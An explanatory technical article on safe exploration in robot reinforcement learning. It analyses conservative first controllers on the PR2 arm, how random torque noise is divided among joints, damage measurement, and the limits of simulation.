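# Safe exploration in robot learning: conservative first controllers and their limits

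## Why a robot's first trials are dangerous

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task by trying something, receiving a score for the outcome, and adjusting its behaviour to score better next time. Roboticists like the approach because it is often much easier to specify what an arm should achieve than how it should move, as Levine, Wagener and Abbeel argued in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015). But the machine has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best on present information but teach it something. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for preventing accidents with learning machines, contrasts a video game, where a bad exploratory action loses a few points, with a robot helicopter, which may fly into the ground.

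*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the "undesirable behaviour or harm arising from the learning process of an algorithm". For a robot arm, this is hardest at the very beginning, when the motors have to move before anyone has seen what their movements lead to.

### A ring and a peg

Levine, Wagener and Abbeel trained a research robot called the PR2 on tasks that included putting a wooden ring on a tight-fitting peg. In each attempt, or trial, the arm starts in a given state with the ring already in its gripper and moves for a fixed time.

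During the trial, the learning program receives the state, a list of numbers describing the situation. Here the list held the joints' angles and velocities, the velocities of two points on the ring, the distance and direction from those points to their target positions, and the torques (turning forces) of the previous step. The program then outputs an action, which on this robot was a set of seven torques, one for each joint of the arm. A torque command sets how hard a motor pushes but not where the arm ends up, so the same command can lift a free arm or grind a blocked one against a table. The PR2 received new torques twenty times a second.

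The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. It is often a neural network, but the ring task began with something simpler, a linear-Gaussian controller:

$$u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(K_t x_t + k_t,\; C_t)$$

At time step $t$, the torques $u_t$ are the sum of a fixed part $k_t$, a correction $K_t x_t$ that depends on the state $x_t$, and random exploration noise. The matrix $C_t$ sets the size and shape of the noise. Without it, the robot would repeat almost the same motion and learn very little about the alternatives. In a related project on the same robot, *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) ran only controllers of this simple kind on the arm during training, so the arm never executed half-trained neural networks.

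The score is a cost, and the robot tries to minimise its expected total over the trial. For a ring at distance $d$ from its target, the main term was $d^2 + \log(d^2 + 10^{-5})$. The logarithm is there for precision because, with distances in metres, closing the last centimetre lowers the squared term by only 0.0001 but the logarithm by about 2.4. A ring almost on the peg therefore has a much higher cost than one on it. Further terms penalised fast joints and large torques, to keep the motion smooth. The cost had no term for a split ring or a bent finger.

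In each iteration, the program runs a few trials, fits a model of how the torques changed the state, computes a new controller from the model and returns the arm to the start. The PR2 needed 20 to 25 trials per task, which took about ten minutes, including three or four minutes of robot motion. The final controller spent extra time centring the ring before pressing down, because friction between the ring and peg was very high and a crooked ring would jam. The program had no data about this friction before the first trial.

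### What is missing on the first trial

*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) gives an outline that fits most methods of searching for a robot policy. The program picks a starting policy or starting actions, often at random, and collects data from the robot. It then repeatedly learns from the data and tries again. Before the first trial, there is no data from this robot doing this task, yet somebody has to set all the numbers in the controller. A linear-Gaussian controller can contain thousands of them.

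Robots still commonly start learning by taking random actions. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a small four-legged robot built for learning experiments on hardware. One of the algorithms they used takes random actions for 5,000 steps by default before it starts learning, which would have taken ten minutes on their robot. They cut this to 2,000 steps, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot, and found that it learned to walk roughly as well.

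Random exploration is dangerous as well as slow, and the danger is the more serious problem. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. This is tolerable if the learner can recover, but a crashed helicopter, their recurring example, cannot fly again to apply what was learned. They conclude that in high-risk settings, a learner needs some knowledge from outside its own experience to avoid such states entirely.

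The obvious outside safeguard is a person ready to press the stop button. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most robot learning experiments up to then had relied on one operator closely watching one robot. This works well when the robot drifts slowly into trouble, but badly when it applies a single large torque. At twenty commands a second, an operator who takes a quarter of a second to react has let five commands through, and a gripper that starts a few centimetres above a table may already have hit it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same objection to human oversight in general, since a learner may take exploratory actions too quickly for people to judge, or take too many of them. The robot's own corrections also come late, after a delay between sensing and acting that *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts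 anywhere from milliseconds to seconds, depending on the hardware and the complexity of the policy.

Later trials can also be dangerous. A partly trained policy may move faster than a conservative first one and reach places the first one never did. But the least is known during the first trial, so any protection has to come from choices people made beforehand.

### Harm to what, and how fast

A bad trial can harm the robot, the object it is handling, its surroundings, or a person nearby. In the ring task, the arm might strip a gear or bend its gripper, split the ring, knock a camera off the table, or hit someone leaning in to straighten the peg.

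Protecting people, nearby objects and the robot itself can require different precautions. A robot can ruin a laptop by gently pouring water over it without exceeding any force limit. A compliant arm, which gives way when something pushes on it, is gentler on a hand in its path but may let a heavy object sag onto whatever lies below. A robot can also overheat while standing still. Lupu and colleagues loaded a cheaper version of their robot so heavily that its joints could not turn, and kept commanding downward torque. After about half an hour, a knee motor reached 72°C and shut itself off, though nobody in the room was in danger.

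A robot's success at a task is a poor guide to whether it causes damage. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) added a damage meter to two simulators of household robots. The robot and every object start with a health of 100 and lose some of it to impacts, crushing, heat or spilled liquid. They tested GR00T, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motion, without any extra training for the tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 8%. The meter covers damage to the robot, the objects and the surroundings, but not harm to people.

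Damage can also be sudden or gradual. A collision is sudden and usually obvious, while wear builds up from motions that are each harmless and is easy to miss until something fails. In the formula Balaji and colleagues use for mechanical damage, a load below a set threshold does not reduce health, however often it recurs. That suits a wine glass but not a gear, and the formula would leave out damage like that to the gears of Leo, a walking robot discussed in a later section. On the Open Ant, repeated impacts wore holes in the feet and stress cracked the leg housings, while dust from the wooden floor slowly changed the friction the robot was learning to walk on. Wear can also undo learning. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that worn fingers lowered one grasping policy's performance by a consistent 5% after as few as 800 grasps.

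### Safe learning and a safe result

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where it matters to keep performance reasonable, or to respect safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because safety in one phase does not guarantee safety in the other. A robot learning to place a ring on a peg could break a dozen rings before it arrives at a gentle policy, or it could finish training without damaging anything and then drop the ring the first time somebody moves the peg.

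Much of the older literature is about the finished policy. García and Fernández divide the methods they survey into those that change what the learner optimises and those that change how it explores, and they observe that most of the first group give little weight to what happens during learning. One such method estimates the probability that a policy will end in an error state and trades it off against reward. The learner has to reach error states repeatedly to make that estimate, which is acceptable when the robot is a simulated helicopter. In an earlier article, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how an agent can avoid damage, or at least limit it, when it begins to interact with a dangerous environment.

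There are several ways to make a robot's first trials safer, and they are easy to confuse because they all look like "telling the robot to be careful".

A soft penalty puts harm into the score. Balaji and colleagues subtract a multiple of the damage from the task reward:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

The three $d$ terms are mechanical, thermal and fluid damage, and $w$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of damage. With the penalty, a simulated robot learning from scratch to place a plate finished the task safely more than 80% of the time, compared with almost never without it. So penalties can work very well for the finished policy. But a large enough reward can still outweigh some damage, and the learner finds out how heavily damage is penalized by causing it. Unless there is already a model of the arm to plan with, a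 penalty has no influence on the first trial.

A hard constraint limits harm instead of trading it off against return. García and Fernández write the general form as maximising expected return subject to conditions $h_i \le \alpha_i$, where each $h_i$ is a quantity the policy must keep at or below a threshold $\alpha_i$. A looser version allows violations with a small fixed probability. If $h_i$ is an average over many trials, it can stay within the threshold even when one trial is disastrous, and García and Fernández list the failure to prevent short-term fatal consequences among the drawbacks of this approach. A rule that applies at every instant is stronger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a helicopter whose software overrides the learned policy whenever it comes too close to the ground. But the designers must know in advance what can go wrong, which is realistic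 for a helicopter near the ground and much less so for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen.

A cautious start changes neither the score nor the rules. The engineer picks a first controller whose first motions are unlikely to do much harm, for instance because they are small. This takes little knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. Similarly, an engineer who knows roughly how heavy each part of a robot arm is can rule out many bad first torques without knowing anything about rings and pegs.

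A robot that starts cautiously can still get into trouble as it explores further. García and Fernández state that initial knowledge alone does not prevent this, because the learner moves on to states that the initial knowledge never covered.

### Why simulation does not settle it

Researchers can run dangerous trials in simulation, as they ordinarily do for walking robots. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that researchers typically trained the early policies for walking on flat floors in simulation and put them on the robot without further learning, and several companies now sell four-legged robots with learned control. Simulation is also faster than running trials on a real arm, which can't be sped up. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues cite a grasping project that needed about 800,000 real grasps, which took two months using between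 six and fourteen arms.

The ring and peg are a harder case because success depends on friction and on fractions of a millimetre. *RM-RL* (2025), a paper on precise manipulation, notes that simulators often miss such fine physical properties. Even a good simulator can be wrong about what matters. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation and tried ten of them, chosen to span a range of speeds, on the real Open Ant. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that did best in simulation came only sixth on the hardware. In earlier runs, some policies had learned to slide forward in simulation by jittering their feet very fast, which the physical robot could not reproduce. A policy from a simulator is a much better guess than random torques, but it is still untested on the robot when the first trial begins.

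Most simulators also do not model damage, so a policy can knock over bottles throughout training without penalty and keep doing it in the real world. Balaji and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm on two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water near a laptop. Policies trained on demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing a damage meter completed the task in 70% of trials, completed it safely in only 5%, and behaved unsafely in 75%. When the researchers filtered out the damaging demonstrations, these figures were 75%, 65% and 15%. Each method had only twenty trials, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

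Learning on hardware is still a minority practice in 2026. Lupu and colleagues say relatively few studies learn directly from physical experience, but give no percentage. Their own robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. Much of the recent hardware work is on manipulation. *RL-100* (2025) applied reinforcement learning on real robots to tasks such as pouring, unscrewing and juicing. *WorldSample* (2026) describes methods that combine live trials with recorded data and a person who steps in when needed, yet it still identifies physical trial and error as the main bottleneck. In these systems, recorded data and human intervention partly fill the role that a carefully chosen first controller had to fill alone on the PR2.

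## Holding the arm near its starting pose

The first controller that ran on the PR2 kept the arm close to its starting pose and added random torques, whether the gripper held a ring, a bottle cap or a coat hanger. It did not attempt the task. In their paper on camera-based policies, Levine and colleagues write that its role was "primarily to avoid dangerous actions during the first iteration".

This controller runs for several trials before the program replaces it. *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (Finn, Tan and colleagues, 2015) used the same robot and ran five trials of five seconds in each iteration. At that rate, the first controller runs for 25 seconds.

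### How the controller holds the arm

The first controller has the same linear-Gaussian form as the ones that later replace it, with average torques $K_t x_t + k_t$ and noise set by $C_t$. Only the numbers are different. If $x_1$ is the start state, an engineer can set the fixed part to $k_t = -K_t x_1$, and the average torque becomes $K_t(x_t - x_1)$. This is zero at the start state and grows as the arm moves away. Levine and colleagues worked from a rough model that treats each joint separately. For one joint with angle $q$ and speed $\dot q$, the rule then comes to

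$$u_t = -p\,(q_t - q_1) - b\,\dot q_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint back to its starting angle $q_1$, with the position gain $p$ as its stiffness. The second term acts like a damper, opposing the joint's motion so that the arm settles instead of swinging back and forth. The last term is the random torque, whose variance is the joint's entry in $C_t$. On the PR2, the noise at each joint was independent of the noise at the others and scaled with the joint's inverse effective mass. The gains came from LQR. The next two sections cover how the noise and the gains were calculated.

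Without the spring and damper, the effects of random torques add up. Ignoring friction, a free joint that receives a random push at every step typically drifts a distance proportional to time to the power 1.5, so doubling the length of the trial nearly triples the distance. Levine told users of the group's published code in a forum thread, Abdalla's *Applying gps for a simple robotic arm* (2016), that with the gains at zero, the first iteration consists of random motor commands. Some robots can tolerate that, but a big, heavy arm might swing around and damage itself.

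The holding rule also makes it easy to set the controller's numbers before there is any data. Finn explained in another thread, Ogunmolu's *PR2 Hyperparms Question* (2016), that the state in the code's PR2 example has 32 entries: seven joint angles, seven joint velocities, and the positions and velocities of three points on the gripper. A five-second trial at 20 commands a second has 100 time steps. Each step needs a 7 × 32 matrix $K_t$ and seven fixed torques, for a total of 23,100 numbers, not counting the noise. An engineer who only wants the arm to hold still can generate all of them from a few settings.

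None of these numbers depends on the task, so the controller behaves the same way whether the space under the gripper is empty or contains a wine glass.

Levine and colleagues used a similar hold for most of their simulated tasks, where there was no hardware to damage. They do not explain why, but a hold probably helps with learning as well as safety. The program fits a linear model to the trials at each time step, and that model describes five trials better when they stay close together than when they scatter across the workspace.

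### What the PR2 learned from this start

Besides threading rings onto a peg, the robot learned to stack Lego blocks, push the wheels of a toy airplane into their slot, put a shoe tree into a shoe and screw caps onto bottles, again in 20 to 25 trials each. In their paper on contact-rich skills, Levine and colleagues found that the learned controllers outperformed a programmed path that came straight down from 5 cm above the target. When the lower Lego block was 1 cm out of place, the programmed path failed in all five attempts, while a controller trained without any displacement succeeded in all five.

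Policies that used a camera took more trials. Levine and colleagues trained a separate linear-Gaussian controller for each training position of the target, and each controller began by holding the arm near its start state. The team first improved these controllers until they were fairly competent, then trained the neural network alongside them.

| Task | Trials for the simple controllers | Further trials while training the network | Total | Success at new positions |
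|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger on a rack | 120 | 36 | 156 | 100% |
| Block into a shape-sorting cube | 90 | 81 | 171 | 91.7% |
| Toy hammer claw under a nail | 150 | 90 | 240 | 86.7% |
| Cap onto a bottle | 180 | 108 | 288 | 83.3% |

At five seconds per trial, these totals come to 13 to 24 minutes of motion. They exclude about 1,000 pictures for which the robot moved the target object through random positions.

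So a robot can learn fine manipulation after a first iteration in which it hardly moves. These experiments cannot show whether the hold prevented any damage, because none of the three PR2 papers compares runs with and without the holding controller or counts collisions, broken parts or emergency stops. The comparison would have been easy to run on the simulated tasks, but there the team measured distance to the goal and distance travelled.

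Even a perfect record would be weak evidence, because each controller's first iteration is so short. If every trial had a 45% chance of causing damage, five trials would still all be clean about one time in twenty. A useful test would be to run the same random torques with and without the spring, hundreds of times, in a simulator with a damage meter like the one Balaji and colleagues built. Until someone does this, the case for the holding controller rests on reasoning about how arms move and the judgement of people who have run them.

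### The argument in four premises

The PR2 papers do not set the reasoning out in full, but it seems to need the following premises:

1. The start state is safe.
2. States near the start state are safe too.
3. The controller keeps the arm near the start state, despite the random torques.
4. Trials near the start state teach the program enough to compute a better controller.

Only the first three concern safety. Switching the motors off on a well-supported arm would satisfy those three, and the robot would learn nothing.

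#### Is the start state safe?

There were good reasons to think the PR2's arm would be safe near its starting pose. People had chosen the pose, and the arm began each trial at rest with the object already in its gripper.

Safe exploration is harder when the arm starts in contact with something. Suppose the gripper's fingertips begin resting on a table, and one joint receives a random downward torque of 2 newton-metres. The table stops the arm from moving, so the spring term stays at zero and doesn't oppose the torque. If the fingertips are half a metre from the joint, they press down with an extra 4 newtons, about the weight of a 400-gram object. That wouldn't damage a table, but it might break an egg. The problem is worse if a measurement error puts the recorded start pose a few millimetres inside the table, because the spring term then presses the fingertips down for the entire trial, and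 a stiffer spring presses harder.

The arm also has to return to the start state after every trial. Levine explained in Abdalla's thread that the PR2 did this with a separate position controller, which received the initial joint angles and drove the arm to them. The gentle hold doesn't affect that motion, so if a trial knocks a bottle into the return path, the arm can hit it. People were sometimes close by at this point too, since in the experiments of Finn and colleagues somebody put the objects back by hand between trials.

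#### Are nearby states safe?

Suppose the gripper starts 1 cm above a glass and 70 cm from the shoulder. The start state is safe because the arm isn't touching anything, but rotating the shoulder by one degree moves the gripper 1.2 cm, which is enough to hit the glass.

The controller measures nearness in joint angles, but the distance to the glass is in centimetres. The start-up cost function in the published code, which Ogunmolu quotes, penalises joint displacement, joint speed and torque, and gives zero weight to the 18 state entries that describe the gripper's position and velocity. It penalises a degree of movement at the shoulder as much as a degree at the wrist, although the wrist moves the fingertips much less, only a few millimetres.

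The easy fix is to start the arm 10 cm higher. An engineer can use knowledge of the scene mainly when choosing the start pose, because the holding rule includes no information about the scene. In a crowded cupboard, though, there may be no pose with 10 cm of free space on every side.

Sometimes the hazard is the object the robot is holding. In one task from Finn and colleagues, the robot started with a small bag balanced on a spoon, and a modest tilt of the wrist could drop it. If the bag fell, someone just had to pick it up. If the robot were holding a cup of hot coffee instead, poses a few degrees from a safe one would be unsafe, however far the arm was from everything else.

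#### Does the controller keep the arm there?

A position controller acts like a spring, resisting a load only after the joint has moved from its target. As an illustration, suppose a joint has a position gain of 20 newton-metres per radian and the gripper, 70 cm away, holds a 300-gram object. If the controller makes no allowance for the object's weight, the joint sags by about 0.1 radians and the object drops 7 cm. An arm can therefore follow the holding rule exactly and still end up well away from its starting pose.

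The arm's own weight is a much bigger load. The PR2 has a mechanism that counteracts gravity, so its controller did not have to hold the arm up. Levine warned users with other robots to compensate for gravity themselves, or the arm would spend a lot of time "interacting with the floor".

The motors also add some uncertainty, because the PR2 cannot measure and correct its joint torques. Its software sets motor voltages, which Levine and colleagues describe as roughly proportional to torque but also affected by friction and damping. A joint may therefore deliver a different torque from the one the controller calculated.

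Gaussian noise also has no upper limit. With seven joints, 100 time steps and five trials, the first iteration involves 3,500 random torques, and on average about nine of them are more than three standard deviations from zero. A single large torque is a limited concern because it lasts only a twentieth of a second and the arm's inertia smooths out most of it. The hold makes large excursions unlikely, but it cannot guarantee that the arm stays within 1 cm, or any other distance, of its start.

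Finally, the feedback depends on correct measurements. Ethan Keller, a student who adapted the code to a different robot called Baxter, reported in Abdalla's thread that the simulated arm behaved erratically. He suspected he had upset the feedback by recording the gripper's position wrongly. Levine had earlier advised him to keep the emergency stop handy and, if he was new to this kind of control, to have someone experienced oversee the first few experiments. This suggests Levine did not think a cautious first controller was enough by itself.

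#### Do these trials teach enough?

An arm can start learning to reach a peg 20 cm away by moving only a centimetre or two. The random torques nudge the gripper in many directions, and the program fits a linear model of how each torque changes the state. The cost function decreases as the held object gets closer to its target, wherever the object is. The program uses the model and the cost function to work out which torques would bring the object closer. The next controller moves the object part of the way, within a limit on how much one update can change the controller, and its trials provide data from further along the path.

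This approach worked over reasonable distances. Finn and colleagues had the robot push a Lego block 30 cm across a table, and the final controller left the block 0.9 cm from its goal on average. In simulation, a three-link snake learned to swim after a first iteration that held it near its initial position.

Holding the arm near its starting pose works less well when the direct route to the goal is the wrong one. In the shoe-tree task, a controller that only reduced the distance to the goal would have put the shoe tree on top of the shoe. Levine and colleagues avoided this by having the user supply an extra waypoint. For the bottle caps, they added a cost term that encouraged the wrist to spin, because people already knew that a cap has to turn. The two-legged walker in their simulations started by tracking a demonstration. In all of these tasks, people supplied information that trials near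 the start were unlikely to provide.

Finn and colleagues had a related difficulty, because they wanted the robot to learn what to look for in its camera images. They expected an entirely random controller to rarely reach interesting states, and images of an arm hovering in place show few objects moving. So they first trained a controller without vision to bring the gripper to a given position. That controller did poorly at the tasks themselves, failing all ten attempts to scoop up a bag of rice with a spatula, but it moved the arm among the objects and produced useful images. The controller they then trained with vision succeeded at scooping in nine of ten attempts. For this task, a person also had to supply an intermediate goal, with the spatula under the bag.

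If the ring starts in free air, trials near the starting pose in the first iteration also produce no data about contact, such as the friction between ring and peg. The ring first touches the peg under a later controller, which the program computed from data about an arm moving freely. Holding the arm near its start therefore postpones the risk of first contact but does not remove it. Any protection at that point has to come from the limit on updates or from outside the learner.

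### A softer hold

Finn and colleagues used a softer version of the same start. They describe a random controller centred on the initial state with low-gain feedback, which they chose in order to avoid unsafe configurations of the real robot. A low gain means a weak spring and a weak damper. They set the feedback with a proportional-derivative rule, an older and simpler recipe in which an engineer picks the two gains directly. The published code offers both kinds of start, and GPS's *Configuration & Hyperparameters* page lists separate settings for each. (GPS stands for guided policy search, the group's training method.)

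No single gain is the most cautious in every scene. With the same random torques, a low gain, which acts like a weak spring, lets the arm wander further, which is bad when there is a glass 1 cm below. But a weak spring also presses back less when the arm starts against a table or someone pushes it. Levine told users of the code that finding reasonable gains takes some tuning, and on a new robot that tuning is itself a series of first trials.

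A gentle first controller also doesn't ensure that later ones will be gentle. In the Lego task, Finn and colleagues tested several alternative ways of processing the camera images. With three of these, the controllers became unstable during training, and the block started 30 cm from its goal and ended up, on average, 24 to 30 cm away.

### When the start is too cautious

Levine's advice in Abdalla's thread was to use as much random motion as the user's tolerance for risk allows. The reason is statistical. The program has to estimate how much a torque moves the arm, and it has to separate that effect from sensor noise and other disturbances. For one joint and one time step, the error of the estimate is roughly

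$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random torque, $s$ is the scatter in the motion from all other causes, and $n$ is the number of trials. Halving the random torque doubles the error, and it takes four times as many trials to make up for this. An engineer who turns the noise down to be safe may therefore need 20 first trials in place of five. The real program does better than the formula implies, because it also uses data from neighbouring time steps and earlier iterations. In the first iteration, however, there are no earlier ones.

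Friction can make the problem worse than the formula suggests. If a random torque is too weak to overcome the friction in a joint, the joint does not move, and the motor wrongly appears in the data to have no effect. A very stiff spring causes a similar problem because it cancels each displacement before the program can observe what would have followed. Starting with little noise can also slow later learning, because the program sets its limit on updates relative to the noise of the previous controller.

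One anecdote looks like an example of this. In *Almost no movement using ROS Control and KUKA LWR 4+ sim* (2018), White asked for help with a simulated KUKA arm running a modified copy of the PR2 code. The arm swung back and forth over barely a centimetre, although its average cost fell from one iteration to the next. White changed the stiffness of the initial controller and several terms of the cost. The cost curve changed shape, but the arm still hardly moved.

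Nobody replied, and the cause remains unknown. Too much caution may have been the problem, but if the hold was too stiff, changing the stiffness should have made some difference. White had also written the software that connected the learning program to the simulated arm, in what he called his first real robotics project, so a fault there is at least as likely. The report is still a useful warning that when the cost includes a penalty on torque, as it did on the PR2, it can fall simply because the arm is pushing less.

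The start does not have to be slow if the settings are sensible. According to GPS's *Guided Policy Search* page, the PR2 example in the published code learns within ten iterations to move the gripper to a chosen position.

### What has replaced it

The PR2 experiments are no longer current research. The newest thread on *gps-help*, the forum for users of the code, dates from April 2020. In that thread, "Do not learn from scratch", a user wanted to train a humanoid robot but expected starting from scratch to be very difficult.

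Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) had already reached a similar view in *Residual Policy Learning*. They describe learning complex manipulation from scratch as inefficient or intractable. They started with good but imperfect controllers and trained a correction on top of them, testing this on six simulated tasks. The systems that *WorldSample* describes also avoid starting from scratch, by using recorded data and human helpers.

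A robot that starts with a partly competent policy learns more from its early trials, because they take place near the goal, where the useful data are. But it loses most of the protection of starting with a controller that keeps the arm nearly still. If the policy can already roughly reach for a glass, the arm will get to the glass at working speed on its first trial, and that trial is safe only if every state along the way is safe.

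## Random torque: how much each joint gets and how it wears the robot

A random torque that barely moves a robot's shoulder can spin its wrist. On the PR2, Levine and colleagues gave each joint noise with a variance inversely proportional to the joint's effective mass. They took the masses from the robot's manufacturer and also used them in the rough model behind the feedback. Their paper does not explain why the noise should depend on mass this way.

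Such a rule makes the motion less even across the joints, because it gives the least torque to the joints that are hardest to move.

### What effective mass means

The effective mass of a rotating joint is its moment of inertia, the torque needed per unit of angular acceleration, in kg·m². The shoulder motor has to swing the whole arm and whatever the gripper holds, while the last wrist motor turns little more than the gripper.

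The full description is the arm's mass matrix $M(q)$, which appears in the equation of motion

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = \tau$$

$\tau$ is the list of joint torques, $\ddot q$ is the list of joint accelerations, and $h$ collects gravity and the forces that depend on speed. The diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the inertia that motor $i$ must move when the other joints hold still. The off-diagonal entries describe coupling, since a torque at the wrist also pushes back on the elbow and shoulder.

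Levine and colleagues used a diagonal approximation, which ignores the coupling. If the manufacturer's values were constants, as the wording suggests, they also ignored the arm's pose, which can change the inertia a good deal. A 5 kg forearm and gripper centred 60 cm from the shoulder add 1.8 kg·m² to the shoulder's inertia, but only 0.45 kg·m² when the arm folds to bring them within 30 cm. Tools change the values too. A 1 kg hammer head 20 cm from the wrist's axis adds 0.04 kg·m², a 40% increase for a joint that starts at 0.1 kg·m².

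Roboticists also use "effective mass" for what somebody would feel on pushing the robot's hand. In Oussama Khatib's work on controlling an arm through the motion of its hand, the effective mass in a direction $u$ is

$$m_u = \frac{1}{u^{\top} J\, M^{-1} J^{\top} u}$$

where the matrix $J$ converts joint speeds into hand velocity. The result is in kilograms and depends on the direction of the push. Suppose the shoulder has an inertia of 3.0 kg·m² and the wrist 0.1, with no coupling, and that a radian of rotation moves the fingertips 70 cm at the shoulder and 15 cm at the wrist, in the same direction. Someone pushing the fingertips that way would feel about 2.6 kg. If the wrist were locked, they would feel 6.1 kg. If they pushed along the length of a fully stretched arm, neither joint could give way and the hand would feel almost immovable.

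ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for the safety of robots that work beside people, uses a cruder estimate of the robot's mass in a collision. It adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, so a robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload counts as 11 kg, whatever its pose or direction of motion.

The PR2's noise rule used only the inertia of each joint, which describes how readily a motor turns that joint. An engineer cannot use it to predict how hard the hand would hit something.

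### The rule worked through for two joints

The following numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not PR2 data. Take a shoulder with an effective mass $m$ of 3.0 kg·m² and a wrist with 0.1, set the constant of proportionality to 1, and let each random torque last one time step of $\Delta t = 0.05$ seconds. The standard deviation of the torque, $\sigma$, and the change in joint speed that such a torque causes, $\Delta\omega$, are then

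$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \Delta\omega = \frac{\sigma\,\Delta t}{m} = \frac{\Delta t}{m^{3/2}}$$

The shoulder's torque noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 N·m and the wrist's 3.16 N·m. A typical random torque changes the shoulder's speed by about 0.01 rad/s and the wrist's by about 1.6 rad/s, or 90 degrees per second. The wrist's change is 164 times as large, although the masses differ only by a factor of 30, because a lighter joint both receives a larger torque and resists it less.

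Other rules divide the noise very differently:

| Variance of the torque noise | Torque, shoulder / wrist (N·m) | Change in speed, shoulder / wrist (rad/s) | Wrist's change relative to shoulder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $1/m$ (the PR2 rule) | 0.58 / 3.16 | 0.0096 / 1.58 | 164 |
| The same for every joint | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.017 / 0.50 | 30 |
| Proportional to $m$ (equal kinetic energy) | 1.73 / 0.32 | 0.029 / 0.16 | 5.5 |
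| Proportional to $m^2$ (equal acceleration) | 3.00 / 0.10 | 0.050 / 0.050 | 1 |

An engineer can make any of these rules gentler by lowering its constant, so the last column is the one to compare. Of the four, the PR2 rule shakes the wrist most relative to the shoulder, and it puts 900 times as much kinetic energy into a typical wrist movement as into a typical shoulder movement.

The shoulder's longer lever makes up for some of this at the fingertips. With the lengths used above, a typical random torque moves the fingertips at 0.7 cm/s when applied at the shoulder and 24 cm/s when applied at the wrist. Under the equal-energy rule, the two speeds would be 2.0 and 2.4 cm/s.

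The wrist's noise also limits how much the program can learn about the shoulder. Suppose 1.6 rad/s is too violent and the engineer lowers the constant until the wrist's typical change in speed is 0.1 rad/s. The shoulder's noise then falls to 0.04 N·m, which friction in a geared joint could easily absorb. Even without friction, if sensor noise and other disturbances are equally large at both joints, the program needs about 27,000 (164²) times as many trials to learn the shoulder's response to the same percentage accuracy as the wrist's.

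The PR2 learned its tasks in 20 to 25 trials, so it can't have had that problem in full. Perhaps learning didn't require such an accurate estimate of the shoulder's response, or pooling data across time steps made up for the weak noise. The noise on the robot may also have differed from the printed rule, and the group's published code gives some reason to suspect this.

### When a quiet shoulder is safer

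The PR2 rule keeps the random motion in a small space, which is a good argument for it. If the shoulder drifts by 0.1 radians, an elbow 40 cm away moves 4 cm and the fingertips move 7 cm. The same drift at the wrist moves the fingertips 1.5 cm and doesn't move the elbow. Someone setting up the experiment can clear a small space around the gripper fairly easily, but may not notice a shelf behind the elbow. The rule therefore suits an arm that works in a cramped place with nothing delicate in or near its hand.

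Random torque is much less suitable when the gripper holds a fragile object. In the example, a typical random torque accelerates the wrist at 32 rad/s². A glass of water held 10 cm from the wrist's axis would accelerate at 3.2 m/s², about a third of gravity, and the direction would change at random up to twenty times a second. The water would probably spill even if the arm never came near anything else.

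The rule is also a poor choice when the fingertips already touch something. If a surface stops the arm from moving, inertia no longer matters, and the force at the fingertips is the torque divided by the lever arm. A typical random torque at the shoulder presses with 0.8 newtons, and one at the wrist with 21 newtons, about the weight of a 2 kg object. Under the equal-acceleration rule, the shoulder presses harder, with 4.3 newtons compared with 0.7 from the wrist.

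An engineer who cares most about the hand could choose the noise there instead, for example by drawing a random force $f$ at the fingertips and converting it into joint torques with $\tau = J^{\top} f$. A force of 2 newtons gives the example's shoulder 1.4 N·m and its wrist 0.3 N·m, close to what the equal-energy rule gives. The torques would rise and fall together, unlike the PR2's independent noise, and the engineer could leave out force directions that might tip a cup. But this noise would move the shoulder more, so the elbow would need more clearance.

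### What the published code does

The printed rule and the published code disagree. In GPS, the function that sets up the LQR start takes the noise from the same calculation as the feedback. For a single joint, the variance has the form

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{v}{1 + g}$$

where $v$ is an overall noise setting that the user chooses and $g$ measures how much a random torque would add to the later cost of straying from the start. A heavy joint hardly strays, so $g$ is close to zero and the joint gets nearly the full variance $v$. A light joint strays more easily and gets less.

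With the code's default settings and the two masses from the example, the torque noise early in the trial is about 0.98 N·m at the shoulder and 0.81 N·m at the wrist. The typical changes in speed are 0.016 rad/s at the shoulder and 0.41 rad/s at the wrist, a ratio of 25, compared with 164 under the printed rule. No stiffness setting gives the lighter joint more torque noise than the heavier one, as the printed rule does. As the stiffness setting approaches zero, all joints get the same torque noise, and as it becomes very large, the noise approaches the equal-acceleration rule. Between these limits, the heavier joint gets more torque noise.

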